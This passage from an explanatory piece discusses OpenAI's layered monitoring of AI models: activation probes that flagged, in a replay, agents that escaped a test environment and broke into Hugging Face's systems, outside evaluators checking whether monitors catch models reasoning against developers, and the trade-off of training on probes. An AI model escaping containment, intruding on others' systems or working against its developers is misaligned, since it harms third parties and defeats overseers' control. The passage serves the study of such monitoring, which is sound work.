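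Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a test of the whole system, of which activation probes are only the first layer. OpenAI replayed the activity of agents that had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the test, but the result suggests probes may now be more valuable as monitors than Nanda assumed in February.

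OpenAI also says, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. In November, it gave four outside organisations access for further assessments. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about working against its developers.

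Monitoring on this scale also makes it easier to train on probes. In his February essay, Nanda thought developers were unlikely to do so soon, partly because their training systems would be hard to adapt. A commenter disagreed and estimated the work would take a few days at most. OpenAI's classifiers now read activations while models generate text in training, one of the steps Nanda had expected to be difficult. For a developer with such a system, the choice between auditing with a probe and training on it depends more on policy than on engineering.
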